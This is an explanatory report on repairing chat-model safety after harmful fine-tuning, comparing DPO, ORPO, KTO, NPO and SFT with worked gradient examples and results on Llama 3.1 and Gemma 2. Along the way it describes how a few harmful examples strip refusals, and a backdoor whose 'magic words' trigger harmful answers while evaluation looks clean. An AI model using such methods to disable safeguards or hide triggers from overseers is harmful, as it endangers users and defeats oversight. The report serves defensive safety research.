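# Which Preference Optimization Methods Best Restore Safety After Harmful Fine-Tuning

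## What does it mean to damage and restore a model's safety?

A chat model is a large language model that its developer has trained to answer requests and to refuse harmful ones. Further training, called fine-tuning, can weaken these refusals, sometimes unintentionally. A model damaged in this way answers questions about weapons, fraud or malware that it used to refuse. Realignment is the attempt to restore the refusals, usually by training the model again. Methods range from training the model to imitate safe answers to preference objectives such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the model on comparisons between better and worse answers.

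### Refusal training and customization

Developers build a chat model in stages. Pretraining on a large body of text teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), which leaves it able to produce harmful text as well as harmless text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate given answers. The SFT loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to each token in an answer, so lowering the loss makes the whole answer more likely. SFT for safety uses examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal. *Antibody* (2026), a paper on protecting fine-tuning services, gives the example of a question about making a bomb and the reply "Sorry, I cannot help you". Many developers then add preference training.

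*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies differ in training their models for safety. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on helpful examples, safety examples and "borderline" ones, which lie between safe and unsafe and keep the model from refusing too much. It then applied DPO to adversarial and borderline data. Google filtered unsafe text out of the data for Gemma 2 and used reinforcement learning to discourage undesirable behaviour. Mistral AI put little emphasis on safety techniques in its 7B model. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Gemma 2 gave unsafe answers to 2% of a set of 1,900 unsafe questions, Llama 3.1 to 35% and Mistral to 53%. Restoring models to their original state therefore leaves some much less safe than others.

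A company can fine-tune a finished chat model on examples of its own work, such as sorting customer complaints or answering questions about contracts. It can do this on its own machines if the developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up the model). Otherwise, it can upload its examples to a provider that runs the training and hosts the result, an arrangement called fine-tuning as a service.

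Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA uses W + (α/r)BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a fixed scaling factor. LoRA trains few values because r is small. For example, a square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million weights, while a LoRA addition to it with r = 16 has about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at the start of training. After training, (α/r)BA can be added into W, so running the model takes no extra computation.

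Training so few values can still damage a model's safety. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 390 harmful examples, it gave unsafe answers to 74% of test questions, whether they used LoRA or full fine-tuning. Gemma 2 gave unsafe answers to 9% with LoRA and 51% with full fine-tuning. LoRA also affects what a repair does. In the same study, they merged the damaging addition into the model's weights, froze those weights, and trained a new addition for safety, so the repair counteracts the damage without removing it.

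### Three kinds of damage

In the simplest case, someone deliberately collects harmful requests with harmful answers and trains the model on them. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) drew attention to the problem with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten such examples, for less than $0.20, and the share of test prompts that drew a maximally harmful answer rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, ten examples and five update steps raised the share from 0.3% to 50%. Ten other examples, which contained no toxic content but taught the model to act as an "absolutely obedient agent", raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share from 0% to 87.3%. The finding has held up on newer models. Zhang and colleagues compromised Llama 3.1 and GLM-4 using LoRA and only 13 harmful examples, one for each category of harm, though Gemma 2 resisted.

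In the commercial setting, harmful examples more often arrive mixed into a customer's ordinary data. In their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) treat the share of harmful examples, p, as the main variable. The customer may have planted the examples or failed to inspect the data, and they consider carelessness the more common cause. In their experiments with Llama-2-7B, a higher p made the model more harmful but hardly changed its accuracy on the customer's task, so a customer who checks only accuracy won't notice the damage. Filtering the data helps, but one moderation model they evaluated let through 7.71% of harmful examples, or about 77 in every thousand, and ten can be enough to damage a model's safety.

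Benign fine-tuning, on data with no harmful content, can also weaken safety, but studies disagree about how much. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions, and its harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, report that after training on 100 benign examples, models that had refused nearly all harmful prompts answered up to 85.7% of them, although accuracy on a science quiz fell by only about 10%. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, found a much smaller effect. Two small safety-trained models, adapted to medicine, law and finance, answered only 3.3 percentage points more of the harmful requests on average, and 10.3 points more in the worst case.

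Training settings probably explain part of the gap. Qi and colleagues saw more damage with higher learning rates and smaller batches. Paramkusham used LoRA, which Guo and colleagues found slows the early collapse but protects less as the dataset grows. Paramkusham trained on roughly 9,500 to 15,000 examples, so LoRA is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The studies also used different models, test prompts and scoring methods. It seems best to treat damage from benign fine-tuning as a risk and measure it each time.

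Some data fall between these categories. Training on insecure computer code can cause emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour unrelated to programming. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) looks for the responsible examples by comparing the weight changes they would cause with those that would produce the harmful outputs. Its best score for separating insecure code from closely matched secure code was 0.865, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

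How hard a model's safety is to repair depends partly on the kind of damage. Guo and colleagues argue that benign fine-tuning leaves the model's internal signals about harmful requests largely in place but disrupts the late layers that turn those signals into a refusal. In their damaged model, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up higher. Starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut harmful answers by half without changing any weights. Training on harmful data may do more damage. In the experiments that Huang and colleagues describe, it made the original refusals less likely and unseen harmful answers more likely, so a repair has to suppress harmful answers as well as restore refusals.

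### Who does the repairing

A provider that runs fine-tuning as a service is in the stronger position because it still has the original safe model, controls the training, and can inspect the customer's data. Research also generally assumes that the provider keeps one set of harmful questions with safe answers and another with harmful answers. Some repairs depend on this access. Safe LoRA, for instance, corrects the customer's update using the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training. Even so, Huang and colleagues note that providers do not usually repeat safety training after each job. Repeating it for every customer is computationally expensive and may undo some of what the customer paid for.

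In the other case, a host receives a finished model from an untrusted third party. Zhang and colleagues assume that this host knows neither the method nor the data behind the damage, so it has to cover as many categories of harm as it can and hope to include the right ones. The host may not even be able to detect the damage. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples whose requests ended in three "magic words", together with 100 refusals of requests without them. The harmfulness rate was 4.2% on ordinary test prompts, close to that of the untouched model, but 63.3% when the magic words were added.

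### What researchers measure

The central measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer:

ASR = (number of harmful answers) / (number of harmful prompts)

Some studies call ASR an unsafety score or a harmful score. Lower is better, but a model that refused every request would have an ASR of zero, so other measures are needed alongside it. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, that the model refuses. General benchmarks test broad ability, and Zhang and colleagues average four of them, covering factual knowledge, school mathematics, reading comprehension and everyday physical reasoning. Such an average can fall for reasons other than lost knowledge. After one round of LoRA training, for example, 21.62% of Llama 3.1's answers on the reading test were in the wrong format. Accuracy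 on the customized task measures whether the model has kept the ability it was fine-tuned for, which it can lose while still doing well on general benchmarks.

When there are thousands of answers to grade, a program nearly always decides which ones count as harmful. The crudest programs search for refusal phrases and count every answer without one as a successful attack. Others are safety classifiers, which are models trained for this task, or LLM judges, which are general chat models that follow written grading instructions. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight LLM judges on identical answers from two Llama models under one attack. A human annotator's labels gave ASRs of 4.2% and 5.0%, while the judges' labels gave ASRs from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge rated the older model as more vulnerable and another rated the newer model as more vulnerable,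 though the human labels showed little difference. The cutoff for harm also affects the ASR. On a scale of 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave an ASR of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Qi and colleagues report high rates even though they count only 5s.

Safety judges both miss harmful answers and flag harmless ones. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. A dedicated classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were false alarms. Three LLM judges mostly raised fewer false alarms but caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which uses 6,442 human-checked samples, reports that LLM judges did only slightly better than chance on adversarial tests and overstated the attack success rate. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety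 Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found judges more reliable on overt harm such as violence than on financial advice. Combining judges partly helps. Zhang and colleagues use a majority vote of three judges, which agreed with human labels on 84% of 200 answers.

### The recovered share

Suppose that a model has an ASR of 5%. Harmful fine-tuning raises it to 75%, and realignment brings it down to 15%. (The numbers are invented.) The damage cost 70 percentage points and the repair won back 60, so the recovered share is

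(75 − 15) / (75 − 5) = 60/70 ≈ 86%

The share lets us compare models with different starting points, but it is unreliable when there was little damage. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, one variant of LoRA moved Gemma 2 only from 2.2% to 2.4%, and a share of that 0.2-point change is noise.

A judge's errors don't change the recovered share if its error rates are constant, because they shrink both differences by the same factor. If a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, the three measured ASRs will be about 9%, 69% and 18%, but the recovered share will still be 86%. However, error rates may not stay constant, since realignment changes the wording of refusals. Paramkusham describes a phrase-matching judge that failed to recognize refusals written with curly apostrophes. As a result, two models carrying an addition trained on safety data appeared to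 have ASRs of 98.5% and 99.5%, when the corrected figures were 10.5% and 24.5%.

Even with a perfect judge, a recovered share of 86% measures only a model's answers to one set of harmful prompts on one occasion. Two realigned models could both reach an ASR of 15%, and so have the same recovered share, but differ in other ways. One might refuse 3% of harmless requests and keep 90% accuracy on the customer's task, while the other refuses 40% and has dropped to 60% accuracy. A model that refused everything would score higher than both, at 75/70, or 107%. The recovered share also doesn't show how long the repair will last. If the customer fine-tunes both models again on a new batch of ordinary data, one model's ASR might rise to 20% and the other's might go back up to 70%.

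## How do DPO, KTO, ORPO and related objectives act on a damaged model?

A training objective, or loss, is a formula that scores a model on its training data, and training adjusts the weights to lower that score. Objectives for restoring safety make safe answers more likely, harmful answers less likely, or both. They differ in the data they need and in how strongly each example changes the weights as training proceeds. Three of them, DPO, KTO and NPO, compare the model with a reference model that stays frozen during training. In realignment, the obvious reference is the damaged model itself, but with that choice the weight updates can shrink before the model is safe again.

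In the formulas below, π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer y after some prompt, and π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference model. A preference pair is one prompt with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (for "winner" and "loser"). In safety training, y_w is typically a refusal and y_l a harmful answer. Any exact sequence of words has a tiny probability, so the formulas use natural logarithms. If a 20-token answer has a log-likelihood of −10, its tokens have a typical probability of about 61% each. At −40 the figure is about 14%. Several of the losses depend on the shift

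s(y) = log π(y) − log π_ref(y)

which is positive if the answer is more likely under the model in training than under the reference, and negative if it is less likely.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest repair is SFT on safe answers. In this notation, its loss is

L_SFT = −log π(y_w)

SFT needs only prompts with safe answers. Its main settings are the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the number of passes over the data. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002 and five passes for their LoRA repairs.

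The harmful answer does not appear in this formula. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so making a refusal more likely must make some other answers less likely, but not necessarily the harmful one. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) reports that training a small model on only the preferred answers from a dialogue dataset made the rejected answers more likely too. This effect may be weaker in realignment, because a refusal shares few words with instructions for making a weapon, whereas the two answers in a dialogue pair are often similar in style.

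### DPO and its gradient

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a reward model R to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to maximize

average of R(y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's, and the positive constant β sets the price of moving. The distribution that maximizes this expression is

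π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R(y) = β · log[π_opt(y) / π_ref(y)] + β · log Z

so a trained model's shift from its reference implies a reward for every answer. RLHF usually assumes that people prefer y_w to y_l with probability σ(R(y_w) − R(y_l)). Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, which is 0.5 at t = 0 and approaches 0 or 1 for large negative or positive t. The term with Z is the same for both answers and cancels. With the margin

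m = s(y_w) − s(y_l)

the probability becomes σ(βm), and DPO's loss is its negative logarithm:

L_DPO = −log σ(βm)

DPO needs preference pairs and a reference model but no reward model. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization, with a learning rate of 0.000001.

The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, shows what each training step does. The derivative of −log σ(βm) with respect to m is −β · σ(−βm). The reference model is frozen, so m changes only through the model in training, and ∇m = ∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l). Multiplying the two gives

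∇L_DPO = −β · σ(−βm) · [∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)]

Because training moves against the gradient, the bracket makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. The factor σ(−βm) sets how strongly the pair counts. This gradient weight is 0.5 when m = 0, which is true of every pair at the start if the model begins as a copy of the reference. It approaches 1 if the model ranks the answers much worse than the reference does, and shrinks towards 0 as the margin over the reference grows. Once βm is well above zero, the weight is roughly e^(−βm), so with β = 0.1, each additional 10 points of margin cuts it by almost two thirds.

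The shrinking weight helps keep the model's output coherent. Rafailov and colleagues tried a method without it that still raises the likelihood of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. On summarization and dialogue, this method produced meaningless text, in some cases one word repeated over and over. They attribute the failure to pushing likelihoods down without limit.

DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls further. This effect, called likelihood displacement, could make refusals rarer in realignment.

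### The choice of reference model

DPO limits how far the model may move through the reference model, not through a separate term, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. Rafailov and colleagues assumed that the reference would be a sound model, normally the SFT model that had generated the answers in the preference data. That assumption can fail in realignment. Zhang and colleagues used the initial state of the model they were training as the reference, which in realignment is the damaged model. They did this to keep the outputs close to the initial ones and so preserve the model's usefulness.

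Suppose, for example, that the damaged model assigns a refusal a log-likelihood of −40 and a harmful answer −10, while the original safe model assigned the refusal −10 and the harmful answer −40. Training with β = 0.1 then moves both log-likelihoods to −30, making the two answers equally likely.

If the damaged model is the reference, the margin starts at 0 and the weight at 0.5. At indifference,

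m = (−30 + 40) − (−30 + 10) = 10 + 20 = 30

and the weight is σ(−3), or about 0.05. The pair has lost nine tenths of its influence, although the model is now merely indifferent between refusing and complying. Going on to the original state would take the margin to 60 and the weight to 0.002.

If the original safe model is the reference, the margin at the start is

m = (−40 + 10) − (−10 + 40) = −30 − 30 = −60

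and the weight is σ(6), or about 0.998. At indifference the margin is −30 and the weight is still 0.95. It falls to 0.5 only when the model has regained the original gap between the two answers.

When the damaged model is the reference, a pair's weight depends on how far the model has moved from its damaged state, whether or not it has become safe. The starting weights also don't show how badly the model is damaged on each prompt. Suppose that on another prompt the refusal is still 20 ahead under the damaged model. That pair starts at 0.5, the same as the pair on which the refusal is 30 behind. With the safe model as reference, the less damaged pair would start at 0.73 and the other at 0.998, so training would concentrate on the worse damage.

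A smaller β reduces the damaged reference's influence. At β = 0.01, a pair's gradient weight is still 0.43 when the model assigns equal probability to the safe and harmful responses. But β also limits how far the model moves in general, so lowering it removes some of the protection the reference is meant to provide.

Saturation slows DPO without stopping it. If every label says that the refusal is better, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and enough training would eventually put the refusal ahead. With contradictory labels, the anchor affects the destination as well. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, prove that if the reference is sufficiently badly aligned, the best solution under DPO can favour the answer that only a minority of labels prefer. In the example, suppose that a share p of the labels for this pair favours the refusal. The loss is lowest where σ(βm) =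 p, which puts the refusal ahead of the harmful answer by

−30 + 10 · log[p / (1 − p)]

At p = 95%, this comes to −0.6, so the harmful answer is still slightly more likely than the refusal. With the safe reference, the first term is +30 and the total is about 59 in favor of the refusal. The calculation assumes that training fits this one prompt exactly, but in a real dataset each prompt often has a single label, and what the model learns from one prompt carries over to others.

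A safe reference is not always available, and using one has drawbacks. A fine-tuning provider has the original model, but a host that receives a model from a third party would have to identify and obtain the original. With LoRA, the damaged model is also the more convenient reference, because disabling the repair adapter recovers it. Any other reference model must be loaded during training or have its log-likelihoods computed beforehand. Computing them beforehand means storing only two numbers per pair, and *SimPO* (2024) notes that separating this step would reduce DPO's memory use, although it is not standard practice. The safe model also was not trained on the customer's task, so if the repair data include examples of that task, a safe reference would pull the model's answers back towards those it gave before customization.

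Rafailov and colleagues suggest a third kind of reference for when the original SFT model is missing, which is a model trained by SFT on the preferred answers. For a damaged model, this means SFT on safe answers, then DPO with the resulting model as the reference. If SFT brought both answers in the example to −30, DPO's weight would start at 0.5 and fall to 0.05 just as the refusal regained its lead of 30. How much this helps depends on how much SFT alone repairs the model.

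Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses the squared loss (m − 1/(2β))², which pushes the margin m toward a fixed target. The target is fixed because DPO can end up always giving the same answer, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives the condition that the target has to be large enough to outweigh a reference that ranks the answers wrongly. With β = 0.1 the target is only 5, so in the example IPO with the damaged reference would stop with the harmful answer still 25 ahead.

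### ORPO

ORPO avoids the choice by having no reference model. Hong and colleagues designed it to combine SFT and preference training in one step. It needs the same preference pairs as DPO, but it works with a likelihood averaged over the answer's n tokens:

P(y) = exp[(1/n) · log π(y)]

The odds of an answer are

odds(y) = P(y) / (1 − P(y))

and the loss adds a penalty to the SFT loss:

L_ORPO = L_SFT + λ · (−log σ(log[odds(y_w) / odds(y_l)]))

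ORPO's penalty is the negative log-sigmoid of the log odds ratio. *RainbowPO* (2024), which compares many preference objectives, gives it in the same form. Zhang and colleagues omit the inner logarithm, which is probably a misprint, since they trained with a standard software library. Hong and colleagues chose odds over a plain ratio of probabilities because the plain ratio, when combined with SFT, suppressed rejected answers too strongly.

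The gradient of the penalty contains the weight

δ = 1 / (1 + odds(y_w) / odds(y_l))

which is near 1 when the model favours the rejected answer and near 0 when it favours the preferred one. If both answers in the example have 20 tokens, the refusal's average log-likelihood in the damaged model is −2 and the harmful answer's is −0.5. This gives P = 0.135 and 0.607, and odds of 0.157 and 1.541. The log odds ratio is about −2.29, so δ is about 0.91. At indifference the log odds ratio is 0 and δ is 0.5. When the model is back in its original state, δ is 0.09. ORPO's weight thus follows the model's current preference between the two answers, whatever the damaged or original model preferred.

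How much this weight matters depends on λ. The penalty's full gradient is

−δ · [∇log P(y_w) / (1 − P(y_w)) − ∇log P(y_l) / (1 − P(y_l))]

and the SFT term adds a constant pull of 1 on the refusal if its loss is averaged over tokens too. In the damaged model with λ = 0.1, the combined pull on the refusal is about 1.1, while the push against the harmful answer is only 0.23. With λ = 1, the two are about 2.0 and 2.3. Hong and colleagues used values from 0.1 to 0.25 for their main models, so at those settings ORPO is mostly SFT with a mild push against the rejected answer.

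The ORPO paper's own test of λ, on a Mistral model and general preference data, is consistent with this. At λ = 0.1, the preferred answers became more likely, but the rejected ones did not become less likely. At 0.5, the preferred answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At 1.0, both became less likely, though the gap between them widened. Compared with the model trained at 0.1, the one trained at 1.0 did worse on mathematics, reasoning and extracting information, but better on open-ended tasks such as role play. A λ above the usual range may be worth testing for a repair that has to suppress harmful answers, but it could also make refusals less likely.

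ORPO takes less compute than DPO. For each pair of answers, DPO requires four forward passes (runs of a model over a text), because the model being trained and a reference model each process both answers. ORPO requires only two because it doesn't use a reference model.

SimPO also works without a reference model. Its loss is −log σ(β · a(y_w) − β · a(y_l) − γ), where a(y) is the average log-likelihood per token and γ is the margin by which the preferred answer should lead. Its gradient weight is therefore high in a damaged model, as with ORPO, but SimPO has no SFT term to keep the refusal likely.

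### KTO's moving reference point

KTO learns from single answers, each with a label of desirable or undesirable, so a developer can use a collection of refusals and an unrelated collection of harmful answers. Preference pairs also work if the developer splits each into two examples. The method takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. In KTO, the reference point z0 is an estimate of how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. The loss for one answer is

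L_KTO = λ_D · [1 − σ(β(s(y) − z0))] if y is desirable

L_KTO = λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z0 − s(y)))] if y is undesirable

The constants λ_D and λ_U weight the desirable and undesirable examples. In theory, z0 is the KL divergence between the two models. Computing it properly would require generating many answers, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it. Within a small batch, they pair each prompt with the answer to another prompt, average the shifts of these answers, and replace a negative average with 0.

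"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" recommends starting with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and choosing λ_D and λ_U so that desirable examples carry 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones. It adds that giving undesirable examples more total weight may suit tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad answers matters most. Realignment seems to be such a task, so the usual settings may not be best for it.

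Unlike DPO's, KTO's gradient weight is, up to constants, σ(u) · σ(−u) with u = β(s(y) − z0). It peaks at 0.25 when an answer's shift s(y) equals the reference point z0 and falls towards 0 in both directions, so examples that the model has already learned and examples that it gets badly wrong both have little influence. Ethayarajh and colleagues see an advantage in giving very hard examples little weight, because they may be mislabelled. They also warn that KTO may fail to learn difficult but correct examples, and suggest a lower β and more passes over the data.

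In the worked example with the damaged model as reference, both shifts start at 0. If z0 is also 0, both answers have the maximum weight of 0.25. At indifference, the refusal has gained 10 and the harmful answer has lost 20. If z0 is still 0, their weights are 0.20 and 0.10, a much smaller drop than DPO's. But z0 may rise if the model learns a stock refusal that becomes more likely after every prompt, including prompts where it does not belong. If that refusal gains 10 everywhere and z0 rises to 10 as a result, the refusal's weight returns to 0.25. The harmful answer is then 30 below the reference point, and its weight drops to 0.05. KTO would keep promoting the refusal and do little more to suppress the harmful answer.

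Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the reference point discourages such blunt changes. If z0 rises with the shift, the loss does not improve, so the model has to learn what makes the answer desirable for its particular prompt. However, to keep training stable, they treat z0 as a constant when computing the gradient, so the gradient contains no direct penalty for a stock refusal. Only examples of harmless requests with helpful answers would provide one.

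Using the original safe model as the reference keeps DPO's weight high but makes KTO's weights low. With this reference, the refusal's shift in the damaged model is −30 and the harmful answer's is +30. If z0 is 0, both weights are 0.05, less than a fifth of the maximum, because KTO cannot distinguish a thoroughly damaged example from a mislabelled one. The weights rise to 0.10 and 0.20 by the time the model is equally likely to give either answer, so training would speed up as the model recovered. At β = 0.01, both weights would start at 0.24, which would largely remove the problem.

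### NPO

NPO uses only rejected answers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed it for unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular training data from a model. They took DPO's loss, dropped the preferred answer, and rescaled what was left:

L_NPO = −(2/β) · log σ(−β · s(y_l))

The gradient weight is 2σ(β · s(y_l)). It starts at 1 if the model is a copy of the reference and approaches 0 as the answer becomes much less likely than under the reference. In the worked example, by the time the harmful answer's log-probability reaches −30, the weight has fallen from 1 to 0.24 with the damaged reference, but only from 1.91 to 1.46 with the safe reference.

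NPO is meant to replace gradient ascent, which reverses SFT by raising the loss on unwanted text. Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point because the loss can rise forever. For a simple classifier, Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that the model's distance from its starting point grows linearly with the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. As β approaches 0, NPO turns into gradient ascent, so a small β removes this protection.

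Gradient ascent and NPO were both tested on a Llama-2 chat model that had been trained on biographies of 200 invented authors. The goal was to make the model forget some of them. Gradient ascent soon destroyed the model's usefulness and left it producing gibberish. NPO was much more stable, especially with a retain loss, an added SFT term on data the model should remember. When asked about the forgotten authors, the model trained with NPO and the retain loss gave fluent but false answers. Models trained with DPO tended to answer "I don't know" even to common-sense questions.

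These experiments concern forgetting facts, and neither the data nor the tests involved harmful requests, but they illustrate a limit of NPO for realignment. The loss makes a harmful answer less likely but does not specify a replacement, so the model could give a different harmful answer, or a garbled one, instead of refusing. SFT on refusals teaches the replacement but does not directly penalize the harmful answer. An objective called DOOR combines NPO with SFT on refusals.

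### What the formulas predict

The table below lists the gradient weights from the worked example, with β = 0.1. In the recovered model, the refusal is back at −10 and the harmful answer at −40. The weights have different maximums (1 for DPO and ORPO's penalty, 0.25 for KTO, 2 for NPO), so only figures in the same row are comparable. The KTO rows assume z0 = 0 and give the refusal's weight first.

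| Objective and reference | Damaged model | Indifferent model | Recovered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, damaged reference | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| DPO, safe reference | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| ORPO penalty, no reference | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| KTO, damaged reference | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.20 and 0.10 | 0.05 and 0.05 |
| KTO, safe reference | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| NPO, damaged reference | 1 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
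| NPO, safe reference | 1.91 | 1.46 | 1 |

When the damaged model is the reference, DPO, KTO and NPO should make their strongest updates at the start and weaker ones later, with DPO's weakening most sharply. A safe reference should keep DPO and NPO updates strong until the model has recovered, but it should slow KTO at first. ORPO should be the least affected by the history of the damage, and at its usual λ it should behave much like SFT.

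These predictions are about individual training pairs, but the attack success rate also depends on several other factors, including the optimizer, which turns gradients into changes in the model's parameters. AdamW, a common choice, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so if the weights on all pairs shrink together, the steps shrink much less. Saturation then mainly shifts influence from pairs that have moved far to those that have not. A high learning rate or many passes over the data could also move a model well past indifference despite the small pair weights.

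The example's gap of 30 is also invented, and real gaps will vary with the prompt, the length of the answers and the kind of damage. Real pairs also don't always set a refusal against a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that preference datasets for alignment typically guarantee only that the preferred answer is more benign than the rejected one. They suggest that with such varied data, the imitation in SFT and ORPO picks up surface wording, while DPO's comparison generalizes better to new prompts. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it doesn't follow from the loss formulas.

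Comparisons between objectives also depend on their settings. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO's best learning rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's, and that a good β for one is not necessarily good for the other. Zhang and colleagues trained both DPO and ORPO at a learning rate of 0.00003. If that rate suits one objective better than the other, part of any difference in restored safety will come from the learning rate.

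## Which objective restored the most safety in a direct comparison?

DPO restored the most safety on average in a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, which appears to be the only one to test DPO, ORPO and SFT on deliberately damaged models. But on Llama 3.1, DPO removed nearly every harmful answer after some kinds of damage and did not help after damage done with LoRA, one of the most common ways to fine-tune a model. ORPO and SFT gave steadier results, mostly leaving Llama answering 40% to 50% of the harmful test questions.

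### How the comparison worked

Zhang and colleagues used six methods to damage the safety of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, with the same 390 harmful questions each time. They then tried to repair each damaged model with each of the six methods and two repair datasets, for 144 repairs in all.

The six methods cover only three objectives (SFT, DPO and ORPO), because four of them are forms of SFT that differ in which values they train. LoRA is the standard form. QLoRA applies LoRA to a model whose frozen weights are stored in 4 bits each. AdaLoRA gives larger additions to the weight matrices that matter most, and IA3 trains only a few vectors that scale the model's internal signals. The DPO and ORPO runs also trained LoRA additions, with r = 16. Below, "LoRA" as a repair method means SFT with LoRA.

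The repair data came from two public collections of preference pairs, safe-rlhf and hh-rlhf. Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 pairs from each category of harm, which gave 950 pairs from the 19 categories in safe-rlhf and 500 from 10 categories in hh-rlhf. DPO and ORPO used both answers in each pair, while SFT used only the preferred one. Every run made five passes over its data.

To measure the ASR, they put 1,900 harmful questions from four public test sets to each model. These were direct requests, without the tricks attackers use to get around refusals. Three judges (Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o mini) voted on each answer. They measured usefulness by the average score on the four general benchmarks.

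### Results on Llama 3.1

The table gives Llama's ASR in percent after repair with safe-rlhf. Zhang and colleagues report the change in ASR from each repair, so each figure here is the damaged model's ASR plus that change. The figures may be off by a point because of rounding. Llama's ASR before the damage was 35%.

| Method used for damage | Before repair | LoRA | QLoRA | AdaLoRA | IA3 | ORPO | DPO |
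|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 74 | 43 | 44 | 44 | 55 | 42 | 74 |
| QLoRA | 68 | 42 | 44 | 42 | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| AdaLoRA | 76 | 41 | 46 | 42 | 46 | 41 | 0 |
| IA3 | 52 | 43 | 42 | 45 | 48 | 37 | 0 |
| DPO | 41 | 46 | 48 | 46 | 47 | 39 | 4 |
| ORPO | 76 | 42 | 43 | 44 | 49 | 38 | 0 |

DPO either eliminated almost all harmful answers or had no effect. ORPO brought every model to 37–42%, close to the original 35%. On the four models seriously damaged by fine-tuning with LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA or ORPO, ORPO's recovered share was 83–93%. SFT with LoRA ended within a few points of ORPO in most cases, which fits the prediction that ORPO at its usual λ behaves much like SFT.

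Averaged over all six kinds of damage, DPO cut the ASR by 40 points, ORPO by 25 and the forms of SFT by 15 to 22. But this average gives full weight to the models that harmful fine-tuning with IA3 and DPO had damaged only slightly. On the four seriously damaged models, DPO cut the ASR by an average of 37.5 points and ORPO by 33. DPO kept a small lead on these four because its complete success on two of them slightly outweighed its complete failure on the other two.

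The average understates how much those failures matter to a host that receives a model from a third party. LoRA is popular and needs little compute, so DPO might fail in the case such a host is most likely to encounter.

### Why DPO may have failed after LoRA damage

The ASRs before repair do not explain the failures. LoRA and QLoRA had raised Llama's ASR to 74% and 68%, slightly less than AdaLoRA and ORPO had, and DPO completely repaired the damage from those two. ASR measures only how often a model gives harmful answers, so two models with the same ASR could still differ greatly in how strongly they favour those answers over refusals.

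LoRA may simply have done more damage. When Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of harmful data, the ASR after LoRA training levelled off at about five examples per category, while AdaLoRA and ORPO raised it more gradually. The damaged models in the repair experiment had trained on 30 examples per category, so much of the LoRA training came after the ASR had stopped rising. That extra training could still have made harmful answers more likely and refusals less likely. Harmful training with LoRA or QLoRA also lowered Llama's benchmark average by 8 to 9 points, while the other methods hardly lowered it.

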